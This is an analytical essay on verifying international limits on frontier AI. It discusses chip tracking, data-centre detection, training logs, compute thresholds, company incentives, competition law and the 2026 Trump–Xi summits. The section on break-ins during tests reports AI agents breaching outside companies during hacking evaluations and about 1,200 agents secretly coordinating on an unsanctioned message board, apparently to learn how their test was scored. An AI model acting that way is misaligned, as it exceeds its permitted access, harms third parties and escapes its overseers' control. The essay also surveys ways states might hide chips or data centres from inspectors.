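Chips are the part of AI most like missiles, because they are physical objects that are hard to make and can be counted. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new AI chip. Customs data, bank records and a register of owners would help them follow each chip to a data centre.

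According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 already require chipmakers to verify who their customers are and how well those customers guard their chips.

Factory counts miss the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect governments could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Anyone breaking the agreement would need only about 3 per cent of that million to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Wasil, Reed and colleagues add in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that a state could make chips at home or rely on older ones, and that buyers could use shell companies to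 hide their identities.

A chip register would show how much computing power each company or army had, but not what it did with that power. This makes it the least intrusive of the four checks for developers, but it could still be awkward for governments. To check TSMC, Chinese inspectors would have to work in Taiwan, which Beijing claims, or trust someone else's count.

### Data centres and power use

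A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and gives off the same amount of heat. It needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below that. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container.

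Electricity records are less distinctive, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. A state could try to hide a site by putting it underground, pumping the heat into a lake or building it inside a power station. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could entirely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one with close to 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

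Photographs and electricity meters don't show whether chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a more dangerous model, so they also reveal few technical secrets. Satellites can take the photographs without a government's permission. But a complete list of data centres would show an attacker what to target, and a government that feared the sabotage on which MAIM relies might refuse to provide one.

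### Records of training runs

Inspectors need records from inside the company to learn what the chips are doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the chip-hours, owner, code and data for every job. Each company would sort the jobs into work that makes AI more capable and work that does not. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check the results.

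Such records could expose a training run that broke a limit, or a company that had moved chips from serving customers to research. They would miss jobs run on someone else's computers. A company could also label ordinary research as safety work, and its executives could lie. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. Even that error would amount to 60,000 chips in a fleet of a million, about twice as many as a run of 10²⁶ operations needs.

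Equipment could make the logs harder to fake. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. Inspectors could rerun parts of a declared training run on computers that both sides trusted to see whether the results matched. They could also compare the computing power used by all the declared jobs with the sensor readings. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but engineers have yet to build or test many of the devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access.

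Giving inspectors more access puts more secrets at risk, because training records can reveal algorithms, data and the trained model itself. Anthropic limited disclosure even when working with a sympathetic outsider, the independent evaluator METR, which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had seen that evidence, but an American company would be far less willing to show it to a Chinese inspector.

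Leaked algorithms could also undermine the agreement. If an inspector took home a more efficient way to train AI, the inspector's country could do more with any chips it had hidden.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how it divides its computing power and promised to admit evaluators from several outside organisations. These evaluators could give governments practice in checking AI companies, although a rival state would probably want its own inspectors.

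### Staff and whistleblowers

People can report things that no sensor will detect, such as a new algorithm, a false label in a log or an order to deceive inspectors. Their reports may also be the best way to find a small hidden site. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards, legal protection and regular interviews, so that staff can speak up even if their employer blocks other contact. American financial regulators already pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information.

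Baker and colleagues note that this approach needs little new technology, but that it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A small project can choose its staff carefully. Even the enormous Soviet biological programme ran for about 16 years before its first important defector reached the West. An AI race might be over in two or three years, so a warning that slow would come too late.

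Interviews may also expose the most secrets, because an engineer who reports a violation may know the company's best methods as well. A government could use the interviews to recruit spies, and its rival would expect it to try. Negotiators could limit the interviews to questions about possible violations and have the two countries conduct them jointly, but a frightened employee would be less likely to speak in front of officials from home.

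### Missiles and software

Inspectors who watched a crew cut a missile in half knew it would never fly. The other side could replace it only by building another, which required a factory, materials and time.

A trained AI model is a computer file. Its owner can delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a drive small enough to carry in a bag. Inspectors cannot confirm that no copies remain, and a thief can steal a model by copying it, leaving the original in place. If a company has released an open-weight model, people in many countries may already have it. Algorithms are even harder to eliminate because researchers remember them.

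Most plans for checking AI therefore concentrate on the chips. Inspectors can count chips, monitor them and, if necessary, switch them off. This works best before and during training, when a developer needs many chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model can take far fewer. Baker and colleagues limit most of their methods to activities that use thousands of chips over several months, but acknowledge that smaller-scale use of a frontier model might also be dangerous.

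### Falling compute needs

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a developer uses 40 per cent of that capacity. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 such chips to finish in that time.

Better algorithms reduce that number. The table shows how many chips would produce the same capability in 100 days if algorithms became six times more efficient each year, and how many if they became three times more efficient each year. MIRI's draft treaty uses the threefold estimate. The power figures assume one kilowatt per chip, including the rest of the equipment.

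| Years later | Chips, sixfold gains | Power, sixfold gains | Chips, threefold gains |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29 MW | 29,000 |
| 1 | 4,800 | 4.8 MW | 9,600 |
| 2 | 800 | 0.8 MW | 3,200 |
| 3 | 130 | 0.13 MW | 1,100 |

With sixfold gains, the site would shrink below 10 megawatts, the smallest size that satellites can reliably recognise, in about seven months. After two years it would need only 800 chips, too few to meet Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale AI. A cheat who spread the run over a year instead of 100 days would need only 220.

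In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had generally guessed too high, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Their mistake shows how hard it is to estimate the computing power used in a training run from outside, even when the company sells the resulting model to the public.

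A fixed limit can become obsolete before an agreement takes effect. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above a set number of operations. Two set the limit at 10²⁷, one at 10²⁵, and MIRI's at 10²⁴. Most of the 2026 Claude models would have been legal under the 10²⁷ limit, and would also have fallen below the Global Compact's lowest threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

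*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. For instance, Plan A's publication of algorithms is safe only while inspectors can watch every group of chips large enough to use those algorithms dangerously. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covered most models, not all, so the strongest might have used more compute. Nesov guessed that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. But Nesov also thought newer methods might have made training about three times more efficient since then, in which case a developer could now match that model with 10²⁶ operations.

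Governments could limit something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and follow instructions. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Anthropic would rather test what finished models can do. Such tests address the danger more directly, but inspectors can only test models they know about.

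### Can the limits keep up?

Supporters of compute limits can answer that the most advanced projects still need large sites and scarce chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) found that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. In this respect, AI is easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield conceded that large improvements in algorithms would weaken this argument.

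A cheat also cannot easily replace AI chips with ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful training run spread over many locations reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Tracking new chips makes the search for hidden ones easier over time. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, a cheat has to rely on an ageing stock that cannot grow.

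Governments can also lower the limit. Anthropic called 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported a California AI law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ to regulators, according to IT之家. At that level, a 100-day run needs about 2,900 chips.

Each time the compute limit is lowered, inspectors have more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 AI chips. Members also have to agree to each reduction. Russia's obstruction in the Wassenaar Arrangement shows how one state can hold up revisions when decisions require consensus. Negotiators could avoid this by writing automatic reductions into the agreement. But if a limit that began at 10²⁶ operations fell sixfold each year, after four years it would apply to a training run on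 22 chips. Lowering the limit might keep an agreement useful for a few years, but probably not for decades.

How much this matters depends on the kind of agreement. Under Plan A, declared projects would keep advancing, so a secret group with 800 chips might only match what others had achieved two years earlier, and the rest of the world would have stronger AI to defend itself with. Under a long ban, the same group could lead the world in AI because nobody else would have moved ahead.

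MIRI proposes restricting research to prevent this, but inspectors would then have to look for restricted research as well as chips, by reading research records and questioning scientists. These two kinds of inspection expose the most secrets.

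## Private developers and economic benefits as strains on common security

Inspectors checking an AI agreement would work mostly on private property. In the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders bargained over weapons that their own governments owned. Private companies built the American missiles and lobbied for orders, but the government was their main customer, and they stopped building missiles when it stopped buying them. A missile earned nothing once it was in its silo. Limits on future missiles therefore saved money, even if scrapping existing ones saved little, and the head of the Soviet arms industry commission wanted the START treaty because of those savings.

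Companies own frontier AI and earn revenue from it. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending for the year, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The Palme Commission put world military spending at $650 billion a year in 1982, when a dollar bought about three times as much.

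Limits would also affect the public. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Under a ceiling on new models, these people would keep the AI they already have but miss improvements, some of which could matter a great deal. Delaying AI could delay cures for diseases, an objection that does not apply to delaying a warhead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

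### A company's share of the loss

A company may accept more danger than its government would, because most of the harm would fall on other people. In the earlier example, a state gained 10 by winning, gained 3 from joint restraint and lost 20 in a catastrophe, so it did better by racing alone only if the chance of catastrophe, *p*, was below about 0.23.

Suppose a company can make the same gains but bears a loss of only 1, which is 5 per cent of the full loss. Racing alone then gives it an average of 10(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 10 − 11*p*, which is more than 3 when *p* is below 7/11, or about 0.64. If a competitor races too and each wins half the time, the average is 5 − 6*p*, which is more than 3 when *p* is below one third. The table compares the game between two states with the game between two companies.

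| *p* | State bearing the whole loss | Company bearing 5 per cent |
|---:|---|---|
| 0.05 | Prefers a race to joint restraint | Prefers a race to joint restraint |
| 0.15 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prefers a race to joint restraint |
| 0.30 | Assurance game | Prefers a race to joint restraint |
| 0.50 | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.70 | Assurance game | Assurance game |

At 0.30, a government that trusted its rival would hold back, but the companies it had to restrain would still prefer to race. At 0.50, a company would gain from a rule that bound all its competitors, but it would not stop voluntarily even if it expected the others to. Its chief executive could sincerely ask for regulation while building as fast as possible.

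The 5 per cent figure is invented, and it fits some disasters better than others. If an AI system killed everyone, the people who run the company would die too, so their personal loss would be total. Shareholders in a company whose AI brought down a power grid would lose at most what they had invested.

Courts could raise the company's share of the loss by making it pay for the damage. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs Donald Trump's science and technology council, prefers this to a system of government approval. In the example, a company that bore half of the loss would still gain by racing alone up to a *p* of 0.35. No court could collect half of the loss after a real catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth.

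The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power. Private companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress capped their liability at $560 million and promised to cover most of that sum. It relied on licences and inspections to keep the reactors safe. Amodei takes a similar view of AI, arguing that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability is not enough without regulation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

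### Governments that need the companies

As a customer, the American government has less power over AI companies than it had over missile makers. The Pentagon's budget request for AI was $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is about a quarter of 1 per cent of what the four technology companies planned to invest two years later.

The government also needs the companies' technology. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a "supply chain risk". According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had turned down. The Pentagon was clearly unwilling to go without frontier AI,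 although it could manage without Anthropic.

The wider economy depends on the industry too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that about 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI by July 2026, and that a record one third of American wealth was in those shares. A president who agreed to a long halt would risk a crash before the other country had shown whether it would comply. The companies have also made spending commitments that assume growth. Fortune put Anthropic's at about $895 billion, or some 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

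Governments can still stop a company for a while. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration's export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Neither government has shown that it could hold back its whole AI industry for years.

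### Lobbying with the race

AI companies can benefit commercially from talk of a race with China. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Scale had won a defence contract worth $249 million in 2022. About six weeks after the advertisement, Wang and two co-authors published the MAIM proposal, which warned against a bid for dominance.

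Other companies have used the argument to oppose regulation. Transformer describes a website, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that warned Californians in 2024 that a state bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it covered only the largest models. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited the rivalry to support requests including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund that raised more than $100 million and opposed, among other things, policies that it said would help China.

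Companies lobby for conflicting policies. Nvidia, which sells most of the leading AI chips, says that America wins by selling them abroad. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and also invokes the danger of a Chinese lead. Both companies may believe what they say. Transformer has its own interests, and it discloses that its main funder has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI and has close links with Anthropic.

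Werner warned in 2024 that such rhetoric could push Beijing into the race that companies described. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. But people in China have noticed the rhetoric. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules to make their case. A company that uses such rhetoric to seek lighter regulation in California can make a foreign government more suspicious without facing any penalty.

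### Open-weight models

An agreement between two governments also has to deal with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

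Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed on a ceiling at the level of today's best public models. If open developers kept up their pace, they would reach it in about three months, and anyone could then remove a model's safeguards and train it further. The two governments could forbid new releases from the leading open developers, which are Chinese and American companies, but they could not recall copies already on computers in other countries. A developer elsewhere could start from one of those copies.

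Companies have commercial reasons to keep releasing free models, which attract users and outside programmers and weaken competitors who charge. In the summer of 2026, a group of technology companies published a letter defending the practice. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, noted that Anthropic had not signed it. Anthropic replied that it had never asked for a ban, but that criminals could misuse such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

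Open-weight models make countries without a frontier developer less dependent on the United States and China, which have most of these developers. The Palme Commission might have welcomed this benefit, but a rule that kept the strongest models in those two countries' hands would remove it.

### Competition law

AI companies might try to slow development together before their governments agree to, but American competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the harms of most such agreements against their benefits, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons. A joint pause appears to be an agreement to limit output, since the companies would agree to stop making and selling new products.

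Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features that would make a pause work also make it look most like a cartel. If each company decides alone whether to stop, there is no agreement to prosecute, but also little reason to expect the others to follow. If the companies commit themselves, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, they create evidence for a lawsuit. A safety defense might fail, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk, but a company that lost could owe three times the damage.

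Companies worried about antitrust liability well before anyone sued them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators to explain what cooperation the law allows. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements, including Dario Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Sam Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

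The industry has asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and prefers a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

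Competition law would pose little difficulty if Congress required developers to stop at certain danger levels, or wrote a treaty with that requirement into American law, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It therefore obstructs pacts between companies much more than agreements between states. It matters for common security mainly because it discourages companies from showing, before governments act, that joint limits can work.

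### Staff and executives ask for limits

Some people in the industry have asked for restraint despite their commercial interests. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, employees of several competing developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison reports 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

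Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a letter whose signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them wanted the ability to pause rather than an actual pause. Axios described their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but the signatories' wish for a way to verify what others do fits the assurance game at least as well.

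On 12 September, Amodei published a plan with three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the plan's general direction within nine hours. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

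Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as letting the companies press ahead and police themselves. There were still no new laws two months later.

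On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation on five subjects: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the general pace of development. Under the proposal, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, and the government could block training or a release. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman called on the same day for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

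Anthropic has begun to follow some of these rules voluntarily. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, it now waits 14 days before using a new model to work on the next one, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the difference roughly indicates how much more restraint a company will accept if its competitors must accept it too. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 per cent that morning, so investors did not expect the delay to ruin the company.

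These calls are the best evidence that private ownership and restraint are compatible, but they are only partly calls for common security. Amodei rejects a pause and wants to keep advanced chips from China. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. A Chinese official could read this as a proposal to make AI safer for everyone while keeping China behind. The Palme Commission, by contrast, wanted East and West to accept parity.

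### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and assessments, while the many businesses that adapt small models for their own use cannot. In September he had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

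Some people who want more regulation also distrust the AI companies asking for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but noted that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but also did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

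The payoff example shows why a company's request for rules is not enough to establish its motive. If rules kept newcomers out and so raised the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, a company would prefer them to a race at any *p* above 0. It would ask for the same law whether it feared a catastrophe or wanted protection from competitors. The Soviet official who wanted START was arguing against his own industry's interest, whereas a company in the lead may gain from a freeze.

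Amodei wants the government to be able to block Anthropic's own models, wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and opposes any shield from lawsuits. A company that sought only protection would have little reason to ask for these things. Sacks is right about fixed costs, but Congress could reduce that problem by applying the rules only to developers near the frontier. It would then have to decide what to do about small models, which may be dangerous too. Sacks's dare also assumes that a company that believes in the danger would stop alone, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would not.

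### Private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states can extend an arms agreement into private industry. Since 1997 its members have had to declare factories that handle certain chemicals above set amounts and admit international inspectors. One listed chemical, thiodiglycol, is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas. Inspectors check that a plant makes what its owner has declared, and an annex to the treaty governs how they handle trade secrets.

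American chemical companies helped to work out these rules and lobbied the Senate to approve them. They wanted to separate their business from poison gas and to protect their exports. Members of the convention restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members, and the industry's association estimated that staying out could cost American companies about $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. However, Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country.

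The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed a similar trade rule for AI. The rule would give companies that fear losing foreign customers a commercial reason to support inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent for limits on AI capability. Nerve gas was never an important product for the companies that accepted inspectors, so the ban only required them to do paperwork and give up some privacy. A limit on AI capability would restrict the product that earns developers the most.

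### The bargain on nuclear power

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offered commercial benefits in exchange for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear power, and countries with the technology promised to help them use it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, which many other members think they have failed to do.

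Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but selling reactors still created risks. India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A year later, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil, which was not a member either, a complete nuclear industry, including plants to enrich uranium. The United States objected, but West German companies wanted the orders. Supplier countries responded to these cases by agreeing on common export rules.

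The bargain depends on telling a civilian programme from a military one. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapons generally need about 90 per cent, so an inspector can tell them apart by testing a sample. But an AI model that finds software flaws so they can be repaired can also find them for an attack. Governments could share such a model's benefits by letting other countries use it through a monitored service while keeping the parameters secret, but those countries would then depend on whoever ran the service.

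Several writers have adapted the bargain to AI. One example in Hatz's 2025 review of nuclear analogies is Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and deny chips to states that stayed outside. Another group proposes an "NPT+", which would let some advanced AI spread under agreed rules on its use. Plan A's offer of data centres and wealth to other countries is similar. Hatz notes the objection, also raised against the nuclear treaty, that a club of advanced states may make the division between members and outsiders permanent.

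### What the nuclear comparisons are used for

Hatz sorted the 43 works into four groups: early control of new technologies, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Private industry's large role in AI is one of the most frequently mentioned differences between AI and nuclear technology, along with the speed of progress, the difficulty of checking software, and the lack of any event like Hiroshima to unite opinion. Most scholars in the review reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has uses throughout the economy.

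Some researchers add commercial competition to the nuclear model. Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, combined the security dilemma with a patent race, in which the first to finish takes most of the reward. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. They also found that competition is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. Plan A calls for closely matched competitors, but under a shared ceiling that removes the reward for finishing first.

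Hatz's main conclusion is that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, make ambitious proposals respectable, or show what is likely to fail. The review's main example of failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not consider an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's advantage. A plan to coordinate with China on safety while withholding the best chips is open to the same suspicion.

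## The US-China summits of 2026 compared with common security

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In 2026 their leaders, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, discussed AI at meetings in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. In American statements from these summits, SI therefore means AI in general, not only AI that far exceeds the best humans. The two governments described the results as follows:

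| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | A "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and talk of guardrails for AI | The same relationship, and a dialogue between the two governments on AI |
| Washington, 23–25 September | An SI dialogue, to meet again by November; a channel for SI incidents | An AI dialogue, to meet again in November; a channel for AI incidents; a future memorandum on military crisis communications |
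| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Minimum guardrails"; human involvement in military decisions that use AI | An action plan for strategic stability; a call by Xi for closer coordination on AI risks and for lasting human control of AI |

### Beijing in May

The Beijing summit left the vaguest record of the three. According to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026), Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When reporters asked what kind, he said he meant the standard ones. The Next Web noted that the summit did not produce the signed text observers were watching for.

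Four days after the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Trump had described the dialogue only as a possibility, but later events confirmed Guo's account.

Specialists disagreed about how much to expect. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the new channels as promising but uncertain. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI were good.

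### Break-ins during tests

That summer, AI agents gave both governments a more concrete reason to talk. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

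Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between late July and early September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

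These cases show how one developer's accident can reach outsiders, though none was a catastrophe and they do not show that an AI system could escape for good. Hugging Face is an American company, but Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also publish their models there. A test in California could just as easily have spilled into the network of a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing would then have seen an American AI system attacking their infrastructure, with no way of knowing that nobody had ordered the attack.

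The break-ins therefore combine two of the dangers described earlier. An accident can look like an attack by a rival, and a frightened government may respond as if it were one. The incidents help to explain why officials concentrated on a warning channel in September, though not why AI was on the agenda in May.

### Washington in September

Officials did much of the work before Xi arrived. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held the first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks in the United States. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel, and his side proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

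In public, the leaders sounded further apart than their officials. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The same day, Xi urged safeguards at the White House, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump may have meant only that China did not want to slow down, which would be compatible with Xi's remarks.

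The two governments then published nearly identical sentences on the dialogue and the channel, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares. The White House had announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council kept calling it AI. The Americans promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese promised it "in" November.

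These differences matter less than what both governments left open. Stan pointed out that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. The Chinese foreign ministry added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises, but its one-page statement had few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, acknowledged "no specific new AI developments".

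### Shenzhen in November

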